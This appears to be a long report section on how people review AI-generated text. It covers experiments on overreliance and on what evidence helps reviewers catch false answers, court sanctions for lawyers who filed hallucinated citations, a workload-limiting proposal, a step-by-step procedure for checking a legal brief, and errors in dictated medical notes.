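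Better evidence would come from watching what people do, but researchers have seldom done this. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research relevant to the chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients and employees. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Nearly all the studies they cover measure reliance. Of the 18 in their main table, six examine checking and two examine doubt. If a new design makes people follow fewer wrong answers, studies of reliance usually can't show whether people checked more or just trusted the chatbot less.

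One study in the review did log people's behaviour. Seventy-seven participants solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a model whose answers contained planted errors. Those who overrelied on it often copied whole paragraphs, and they accepted false information even after hesitating over it. Telling them to be sceptical would not have been enough, because they already had doubts.

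### What the rules ask of reviewers

Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued in July 2024, places duties on managers as well as on the lawyers who use AI. According to Briefpoint, a lawyer remains responsible for the accuracy of everything she submits to a court, and a firm's management must set clear policies on AI and train its staff. The opinion is guidance and doesn't bind courts.

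The European Union's AI Act goes further towards the human-factors view. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by detecting problems and overriding the output. It names automation bias and says that overseers should be able to remain aware of it. But awareness may not be enough, since wrong recommendations still misled the physicians in the Pakistani trial, who had all taken a course on AI.

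Naito objects that such laws specify what reviewers must do but not how reviewing capacity will keep up with the volume of generated text. A system could meet Article 14's design requirements even if an employer gives each overseer far more output than she can read.

Article 14 also provides little evidence so far, because its duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has moved the start dates for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and, for AI built into regulated products, August 2, 2028. The high-risk category covers some tools that help judges research the law, but it wouldn't ordinarily include a chatbot that a lawyer uses to draft a brief.

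### How far responsibility extends beyond the individual

In *Rivera v. Triad Properties Corporation* (2026), Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, held both Joshua Watkins and his former law firm, Burrill Watkins, responsible after Watkins used AI to make false statements of law in a business dispute. The firm said it had no reason to know and had acted quickly to put things right.

Manasco did not accept this as a reason to spare the firm. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* reproduces part of her order. She was concerned about the firm's apparent lack of controls over AI tools that it paid for and encouraged its lawyers to use. The firm had not explained how it enforced any AI policy or would prevent future misuse. She reprimanded Watkins and the firm and removed both from the case. The firm had to pay $11,453 to one group of defendants, and it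 shared liability with Watkins for $35,603.90 to another group.

*Rivera* extends responsibility only to a limited degree. Rule 11 already makes firms answer for their lawyers' violations in most cases, and Manasco called the firm's plea of ignorance "both old and ordinary". The missing controls made it harder for the firm to argue for an exception. Manasco did not rule that firms must give reviewers enough time or limit the number of drafts they handle.

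The case is also weak evidence about lawyers who try to check and fail, because Manasco found that Watkins had repeatedly and intentionally misled the court and had changed his story when it suited him. More time might not have helped a lawyer like that, but requiring a colleague to look up every citation could have.

The year before, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, Manasco had dealt with a different kind of firm, Butler Snow, whose internal controls had not stopped its lawyers' false citations. Ralph Artigliere, a retired judge, discusses the case in *When AI Policies Fail* (2025). Manasco said that the fines and public embarrassment in earlier cases had not been enough to deter lawyers. She disqualified the lawyers responsible, referred them to the bar and made them tell their clients and other courts.

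A written policy can help a firm even when it fails to prevent the error. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, the Delaware case, the firm avoided sanctions because it had a clear policy. Bloomberg Law's *Texas NAACP President Apologizes, Avoids Sanctions for AI Errors* reports that Gary Bledsoe, a civil rights lawyer, also avoided sanctions after he apologised for a brief full of mistakes and worked with an ethics expert who supplied an AI policy for his staff to sign. The judge called this "exactly the right response".

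Firms need an incentive to write such policies, and these decisions provide one. But a firm can tell its lawyers to verify everything, leave their workload unchanged, and point to the policy when one of them fails to do so. Elish warned about something similar. A judge can reduce this risk by asking how the firm enforced its policy, as Manasco did in *Rivera*.

Courts have occasionally looked at how lawyers supervise each other. A federal magistrate judge in California fined Lenden Webb mainly for failing to oversee a colleague who filed fabricated citations. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) says such rulings appear to be rare. In Maine, a federal judge ordered Kelly Guagenty to take a course on AI and create "clear procedures" at her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge*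 (2026).

Outside the legal profession, the organisation can be held entirely responsible. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Customers can reasonably expect a company to have checked its own statements, whereas a court expects a lawyer to do the checking.

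### Limiting what reaches the reviewer

Naito would address overload by controlling how much work reaches reviewers. No person or AI system would judge the content of work when deciding whether to admit it, but people would still judge the content of whatever they review. An AI gatekeeper could make the same kinds of errors that appear in the text it screens, and a human gatekeeper would use up the time the scheme is meant to save.

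The proposal, which Naito calls Flow-by-Flow, estimates the work in each submission from features that a program can count, such as pages and references. Each count is divided by the median for past submissions in the same field to give a value x. The score is then

S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

The weights w reflect how much each feature adds to reviewing time. If both weights are 1, a submission with twice the usual length and three times the usual references scores 6. Because no factor can fall below 1, a submitter can't offset a long reference list with a very short text.

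The institution also sets a firm limit on its reviewers' hours, and unfinished work waits until the next period. Anyone whose submission scores above a threshold must spend some of their own time before the submission joins the queue. Naito's example is waiting at an office that checks identity, which would be tedious to repeat for a thousand generated filings. Naito does not recommend this version as it stands, partly because it would be hardest on people with disabilities and those who live far away.

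More accurate AI would not necessarily remove the need for such limits. If AI triples the number of applications to a regulator, and better screening halves the share of harmful applications that the regulator approves, the number of harmful approvals still rises by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5).

The scheme is untested. In a simulation with assumed values, work exceeded capacity a median of three years later than with hiring and training alone. The scheme usually lost this advantage if submitters learned to get around the score within about six years. Naito also accepts that a cap on filings would be hard to justify in court, where access is a right.

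The argument covers only work that no mechanical check can verify. A program can look up whether a case exists, so the argument doesn't apply to invented cases. It is more relevant to whether a real case supports a lawyer's point. A law firm could apply the same idea by sending each reviewer only as many drafts as she has time to check against the sources, which wouldn't restrict anyone's access to court.

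### Evidence that would separate the views

If carelessness is the main cause, clear warnings and heavier penalties should reduce errors even when the workload and tools stay the same. If the main cause is the way the work is arranged, changing it should reduce errors among the same reviewers under the same penalties. Neither result would fully settle who deserves blame, because a court can reasonably fine a lawyer for skipping an easy lookup even if most lawyers in her position would have skipped it.

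The evidence on warnings is discouraging. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, with 400 people, a permanent disclaimer was one of three measures that reduced overreliance in some settings, but the measures generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad. Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising, since it helped them detect errors in three kinds of task.

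The experiment by Beck and colleagues comes closest to comparing the two views. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect, but people accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct any error they marked. This favours the view that how the work is arranged matters, although the stakes were much lower than for a lawyer who could lose their licence.

No good test has shown whether penalties reduce errors. Charlotin's count of court matters rose while judges were sanctioning lawyers, but it doesn't measure how often filings contain errors, and it might have risen even faster without the sanctions. For a proper test, researchers would take random samples of filings from courts that had imposed a severe penalty and from similar courts that had not. They would look up every citation and compare the number of errors per filing before and after the penalty.

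Knowing how errors are spread among reviewers would also help. A firm can retrain or replace a few people who pass most of the false claims, but replacing people will do little if almost everyone passes some. In the patient-message simulation, only one of the 20 physicians dealt with the errors in all four faulty drafts, which points to a weakness that most reviewers share. But the open-source figures suggest that a few contributors can have a large effect.

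A firm could test its reviewers by planting known errors in drafts, as long as it removed them before the drafts left the office. Naito would use an institution's records to find the workload at which errors begin to rise, and similar audits to detect any later decline in reviewing. If a lawyer catches the planted errors when she has ten drafts a week but misses them when she has 30, she probably has too much to review. If she misses them at both levels, the firm should look at how she checks.

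## Which kinds of evidence and procedure help reviewers catch errors

A reviewer with enough time still needs something to compare the draft with. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, made the most direct comparison of what reviewers can use. They asked 162 American adults to judge whether AI-generated answers were right, and varied the material each person had for checking them.

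### The source, a passage or an explanation

The answers came from three news articles about threatened animals. For each article, a small open model, GPT-OSS 20B, had filled in five fields, such as where the study took place and what it found. All of its answers were right, so the researchers had the same model write plausible wrong ones and mixed them in until about 30% were false. One wrong answer gave Alberta as the location of a study done in Scotland.

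Each participant worked in one of three groups of 54:

- The first group had the whole article.
- The second had the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked as closest to the answer.
- The third had a language model's explanation of the answer and could not open the article.

The first two groups could check independently because people had written the article. The third group checked inside the same tool. The last two rows of this table are estimates calculated from the published averages.

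| | Whole article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| False answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| True answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups, but the explanation group caught significantly fewer of the false answers than either of the other two.

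### How similar accuracy can hide different errors

Accuracy counts two kinds of mistake as equal: accepting a false answer and rejecting a true one. Let p be the share of answers that are false, f the false-pass rate, A the share of answers that people accept and C the share they judge correctly. Accepted true answers count towards both A and C. Accepted false answers count only towards A, and rejected false answers only towards C. Subtracting one from the other gives

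A − C = p(2f − 1), so f = ½ + (A − C) / 2p

For the explanation group, f = 0.5 + (0.865 − 0.808) / 0.6, or about 0.6.

If 30 of 100 answers were false, a reviewer with the whole article would accept about 8 of the false answers and reject about 6 of the true ones. A reviewer with the explanation would accept about 18 false answers and reject only one true one. The totals are fairly close, at 14 and 19 mistakes, but a lawyer who rejects a real citation loses a few minutes, while accepting a false one can lose her client the case.

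Overall accuracy is even more misleading when errors are rare. If only 2% of the answers were false and the groups behaved as before, the explanation group would be right 97% of the time and the article group 91%. An office that chose its review method by overall accuracy would then pick explanations, even though reviewers using them accept more than half of the false claims.

The participants probably didn't notice the difference either, since all three groups were about equally confident in their judgments. The explanation group trusted the AI behind the answers more, rating their trust at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the article group and 4.3 in the passage group. But they didn't trust the explanations any more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages.

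Irons and colleagues connect this with older research on automation. Software that gathers information usually helps people, but software that also recommends a decision can make them worse at catching its mistakes. The keyword search only found paragraphs, whereas the explanation gave reasons for a verdict.

### What the comparison leaves open

The explanations were close to a worst case. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but had instructed that AI to justify the answer. Even so, it sometimes explained why a false answer was wrong. Without that instruction, it would presumably have disagreed more often, and the group's false-pass rate would have been lower.

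The participants were members of the public with no stake in the articles, and the researchers had edited the false answers to match the true ones in form and detail. Professional reviewers might do better, but the analysis left out work by people who hadn't opened their supporting material, and many office reviewers don't open theirs. The 26% estimate therefore describes people who had opened the source at least once, which means that opening a source isn't enough to catch every error.

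Accuracy also depended on the type of answer. On short facts, such as a location, the groups were about equally accurate. On lists and summaries, people with the whole article did better than people with the explanation. People with passages scored in between and were quicker to reject answers, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm a summary. This exploratory analysis suggests that passages work well for checking a date or a quotation but are riskier for checking what a court decided.

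### Links that people leave unopened

The CSIRO participants had a button beside every answer that opened the evidence. Users of a chatbot usually get a list of links, and many ignore them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested what such links and explanations do to people's answers. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers and a reply from a fictitious assistant called Theta. The researchers had prepared the replies with ChatGPT and Perplexity, and half of them were wrong. This is how often participants gave the same answer as Theta:

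| Theta's reply contained | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with so many wrong answers because the researchers picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. The useful comparison is within each column. Explanations raised agreement whether Theta was right or wrong. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which is what a reviewer needs from a check. When a wrong answer came with both an explanation and links, agreement was almost the same as when it came with neither.

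The links helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong and supplied links, people who opened at least one got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they opened none. Those who opened links also took about twice as long over the questions. They may have been more careful people, so the links may not explain the whole difference. As in the CSIRO experiment, people could open good evidence and still keep the wrong answer. The linked pages were relevant and generally accurate, yet people who opened them were right only 37% of the time.

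Some participants treated the mere presence of links as a sign of credibility. That would be more dangerous with a product whose links are broken or irrelevant, because a reader who never opens them wouldn't notice.

Explanations did help when they contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. When a wrong explanation was inconsistent, 69.7% of people agreed with it, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Reviewers can use such contradictions, but they can't count on finding one, because only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations had any.

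### Evidence in the same window

A later experiment found no sign that explanations made people rely more on wrong advice. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. A model predicted whether each claim was true, and half of its predictions were wrong. Participants could accept the prediction or choose to do more research, and they could also open the two documents on which the model had based its prediction.

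The group that saw an explanation of the verdict accepted 39.5% of the wrong predictions, the group that saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty accepted 32.1%, and the group that saw neither accepted 35.5%. These differences could easily be due to chance.

The most likely reason the results differ from Kim's is that people read the evidence. Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Warren and colleagues point out that the documents were in the same window, whereas Kim and colleagues linked to outside websites. The explanations also quoted or cited the documents, so readers could see where to look. Fact-checking may also have seemed more serious than answering trivia.

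The form of the question may also have mattered. Kim's participants had to choose one of two answers, so anyone who doubted Theta's answer had to choose the other one. Warren's participants could reject a prediction by asking for more research, which they never had to carry out. In the annotation experiment by Beck and colleagues, people accepted more wrong suggestions if they had to correct the ones they rejected, which suggests that making rejection easy helps reviewers catch errors.

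The three experiments suggest that explanations are most harmful when they replace the evidence, as they did for the CSIRO group, and less harmful when the evidence is beside them. This remains an inference, because Kim's experiment combined explanations with links, but none of the three compared explanations with and without the evidence itself. Warren's sample could also have missed a small effect.

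Participants read less when they were given an explanation: 83% of those without one opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. Reading less did no measurable harm in this study, but the researchers had checked and edited the explanations. A reviewer who reads only the explanation won't notice if the model has misquoted its evidence.

Participants accepted more than a third of the wrong predictions even though they could open the documents with one click. Some judged documents by whether they contained statistics, because the researchers had removed the sources' names. A lawyer knows which court wrote a judgment, but she may be tempted to judge the same way when a brief relies on figures from an unfamiliar report.

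### Measures that make people more doubtful

An organisation can also try to make its reviewers more careful without changing the evidence they see. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of doing this with 400 people, who answered logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many beans or sweets were in a jar. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. A control group saw the advice unchanged, and each of the others saw one of these versions:

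- **Disclaimer:** the advice carried a warning to verify it.
- **Uncertainty highlighting:** colour marked the words about which the model was least certain.
- **Implicit answer:** the advice gave reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it, so people had to work it out.

The measures reduced overreliance in some conditions but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and using one's own judgment when the model is wrong. People rejected more bad advice, but they also rejected more good advice.

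A warning helps little if it makes a reviewer reject more claims without making her better at choosing which to reject. Suppose that 10% of claims are false, and that she accepts 60% of the false ones and 90% of the true ones. After a warning, she is more suspicious of everything and accepts 50% of the false claims and 75% of the true ones. She accepts fewer false claims than before, but they still make up 6.9% of the claims she accepts.

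The disclaimer was the simplest measure and the only one that improved appropriate reliance, though only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and gave people a worse impression of the advice. It also marks words to which the model assigned a low probability, which are not necessarily false. It could highlight a real but unusual case name more strongly than an invented but common-sounding one. Implicit answers helped people rely on themselves more successfully in both tasks, but took significantly longer to read.

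The tasks may explain some of these disappointing results. Bo and colleagues deliberately chose questions that a search engine couldn't answer, so participants who became suspicious could rely only on their own reasoning. A warning might help more in a law office, where a suspicious reader can look up the case. But Blanchard and colleagues found that the wider evidence on warnings is weak. In one study they review, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of the particular false claims they read.

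### Seeing the evidence before the answer

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people before they can accept a suggestion, usually by making them decide for themselves first or by delaying the model's answer. It should weaken anchoring, because reviewers form their own view before they see the draft. Blanchard and colleagues list an experiment on nutrition decisions from which Buçinca and colleagues concluded that the technique can reduce overreliance. Bo's experiment can't show whether the technique reduces overreliance, because all participants, including the control group, answered alone first.

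This procedure adds work because reviewers have to form a judgment on every item, including the many that the model gets right. A reviewer who is short of time may type anything to get past the prompt.

*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering system built for food scientists that shows the evidence before the answer. The system draws on FoodAtlas, a database of facts that software extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers. In a first study, five students used an ordinary chat window with tables of retrieved facts beside it. The researchers had introduced errors, for instance by swapping the meanings of positive and negative links between chemicals and diseases. Some students anchored on the answer, and some trusted the tables too readily.

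Six people with food-science experience then used the new design. They inspected evidence before the answer appeared and traced some discrepancies to how the system had interpreted a term. The study had no comparison group, so it shows that experts can work this way, but not that doing so helps them catch more errors.

When someone asked the first version of the system why spinach is good for gout, it recognised "gout" but not "spinach" as something to look up. The only visible clue was a row missing from a table. Lee and colleagues conclude that users can't verify information that is missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge. Similarly, a lawyer may confirm every case that a research tool found and never learn of a decision against her that the tool missed.

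### Testing reviewers with planted errors

All of these experiments depended on errors that the researchers knew about, and an organisation can measure its own reviewers by planting known errors too. The main difficulty is the number of errors it needs. If a reviewer catches all 20 planted errors, her true false-pass rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If she catches all 60, it could be as high as about 5%. Most offices would have to collect results over months or combine results from several reviewers.

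A reviewer's score on planted errors applies only to the kinds of error planted. A reviewer who finds every invented case might still miss an exaggerated holding, so a test should include both, as well as altered quotations and missing qualifications. Writing realistic errors also takes time.

Planted errors might also make reviewers more alert by making errors more common. That would be a benefit, but the measured detection rate would then overstate the rate on drafts without planted errors. The experiments used planted errors only to measure participants, so they don't show whether regular tests improve reviewing.

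### A procedure for a legal brief

The evidence supports a procedure in which a person compares every claim with its source and can't finish the review without opening each source. Most of the steps are ordinary legal practice, but their order is partly based on the experiments.

1. **Fix the text.** Nobody edits the brief during the check. If a person or a model changes a passage afterwards, the claims in it go through the check again.
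2. **List every claim.** A single sentence may contain three: that a case exists, that the court used certain words, and that it decided a certain point. The list should include statements of law or fact that have no citation.
3. **Open each source and confirm that it exists.** The reviewer gets the judgment from a court or a legal database, not from an excerpt in the chat. The name, court, date and citation must all belong to the same decision.
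4. **Match each quotation.** She searches the judgment for the exact words and reads what surrounds them, since the court may have been quoting a party it went on to reject.
5. **Decide what the source supports before rereading the draft.** She writes one line on what the court decided about the point and notes the page. Then she compares her line with the brief's description.
6. **Look for later changes.** A citator, a service that lists later decisions citing a case, can show that another court has overruled it.
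7. **Record the result.** Each entry gives the claim, the page that supports it, the reviewer's name and the date. Any claim without a complete entry comes out of the brief.

The list stops the reviewer from opening only the sources that look odd. It also shows how many claims are still unchecked when the deadline arrives.

Step 5 is a form of cognitive forcing. A lawyer who reads the brief's account first will tend to look for sentences in the judgment that fit it, and most judgments contain some. A colleague can make the test stricter by giving her only the citation and a neutral question, such as "What does this case decide about late claims?" Nobody seems to have tested this step on lawyers, and it will slow them down, so a firm could reasonably reserve it for the cases on which the argument depends.

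The page number in step 7 lets someone else repeat the check in a minute or two. A supporting page that a colleague may look at is harder to invent than the "typical" procedure the lawyer described in *Jimenez-Fogarty*. The reviewer could still copy page numbers from the draft, so occasional spot checks are worthwhile. If 4 of 40 entries are bad and a partner checks 8 at random, the partner has about a 61% chance of finding at least one bad entry.

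Each claim on the list should have one person's name beside it, and that person should be responsible for the claim and have the power to remove it. Three people can split the list to save time, as long as no two of them share a claim.

This procedure is slow: in the earlier example, reading the relevant passage for each of 40 citations took nearly seven hours. Software that displays the passage beside each claim could reduce the time, as the CSIRO results suggest, as long as the reviewer can open the whole judgment when the passage isn't enough.

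The procedure also starts from the draft, so it can't find a relevant case that the draft leaves out. To find one, someone has to start from the legal question and search without looking at the draft. No one has measured what share of false claims the full procedure would miss. People in the CSIRO experiment who had the whole article still accepted roughly a quarter of the false answers, which is a good reason to make reviewers write down the passage that supports each claim. A reviewer who can't find a passage then knows that the claim may lack support, which they could overlook if they only had to tick a box.

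### What automated citation look-up catches

A program can do much of the existence check in seconds. It searches a database for each citation and compares the record it finds with the name, court and date in the brief. If the citation belongs to another case, as it did with the invented *Varghese* decision, that is strong evidence of an error. A missing record is weaker evidence, because databases omit some unreported and very recent decisions.

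That third result causes trouble when fabrications are rare. Suppose a program checks 1,000 citations, of which 1.23% are false, the rate for the best GPT-4o release that Liu and colleagues tested. If the program flags 94% of the false ones, as the academic citation checker did with the NeurIPS fabrications, and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones, it will flag about 12 false citations and 49 real ones, so about one warning in five will be right.

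A reviewer who has dismissed several false alarms may dismiss the next warning too. Schwartz's search for *Varghese* correctly found nothing, but he explained the result away. An office can prevent this by requiring someone to find the flagged case in another database or remove the citation. The program still saves a lot of work, because a person has to search further for about 61 citations instead of 1,000.

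The other 939 citations still need reading, because a match doesn't show what the court decided. In Demir's tracker, 42% of the court matters involved real authorities that were misdescribed, and existence checks would not have caught those errors.

A text search adds protection against invented quotations. It would also have caught the sentence from *Daubert* that the Lexos brief attributed to another case. It will wrongly flag some quotations that a lawyer has properly shortened or changed in brackets, but a person can resolve these quickly. It can't detect a genuine quotation used out of context. A second model with access to the passage can help reviewers choose which descriptions to read first, but it misses too many errors for reviewers to rely on it to skip any.

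### Why doctors' dictated notes came out well

Reviewing drafts works well in at least one setting. For the dictated medical notes mentioned in *For the record*, review cut the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It seems likely that review helped because the doctors remembered what they had meant to say.

In the original study, professional transcriptionists corrected most of the errors, rather than the doctors who had dictated the notes. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, examined 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated in 2016 at two American health care organisations. Software transcribed each recording, a transcriptionist edited the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared each version with their own transcript of the recording.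 They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Such errors in all 217 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| Signed by the doctor | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The percentages are shares of notes with at least one such error. Transcriptionists cut the number of errors by 91%, and doctors then cut the remainder by about half. Transcriptionists had not met the patients, so they can't have relied on memory. They normally play back the dictation while they edit, so they can compare the text with the doctor's own words.

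The doctors' corrections are consistent with the idea that memory can serve as independent evidence. Some of the software's errors sounded plausible, such as writing "no distal biliary obstruction" when the doctor had said there was one, or giving a 17-year-old patient's age as 70. Someone who had treated the patient would have a good chance of noticing these errors, but a stranger reading only the note would have little. Half of the doctors signed within about 23.5 hours of getting the note back, when many probably still remembered the case.

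But the doctors could also have checked the patient's chart, used their general medical knowledge or noticed that a sentence made no sense. Speech-recognition software often produces nonsense, which a language model rarely does. And the doctors saw only the errors that a professional had already missed, so their results aren't directly comparable with the transcriptionists'. To isolate the effect of memory, researchers could ask the doctor who dictated each note and a colleague in the same specialty to review it after different delays. If memory helps doctors catch errors, the doctor who dictated the note should catch more than the colleague, and the difference should shrink as the delay grows.

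In one case, a doctor prescribed oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped the words for "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor caught the error. The remaining sentence was a complete and ordinary prescription, so nothing on the page showed that words were missing.

Reviewers have to remember more with newer systems, which record the whole consultation and use a language model to decide what belongs in the note. According to *For the record*, studies suggest that models make up about 1.5% of the sentences in such notes and leave out about 3.5% of the sentences in the transcript that they should have used. Of the made-up sentences, 44% could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected.

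A doctor checking a note she dictated only needs to recognise her own sentences. With these systems, she has to recall a conversation, including the parts the model left out. She could use the recording to settle any doubt, but some products delete it automatically, and the review favours deletion where appropriate. Deletion protects patients' privacy, but if it happens before the doctor signs the note, she can only check the note against her memory.
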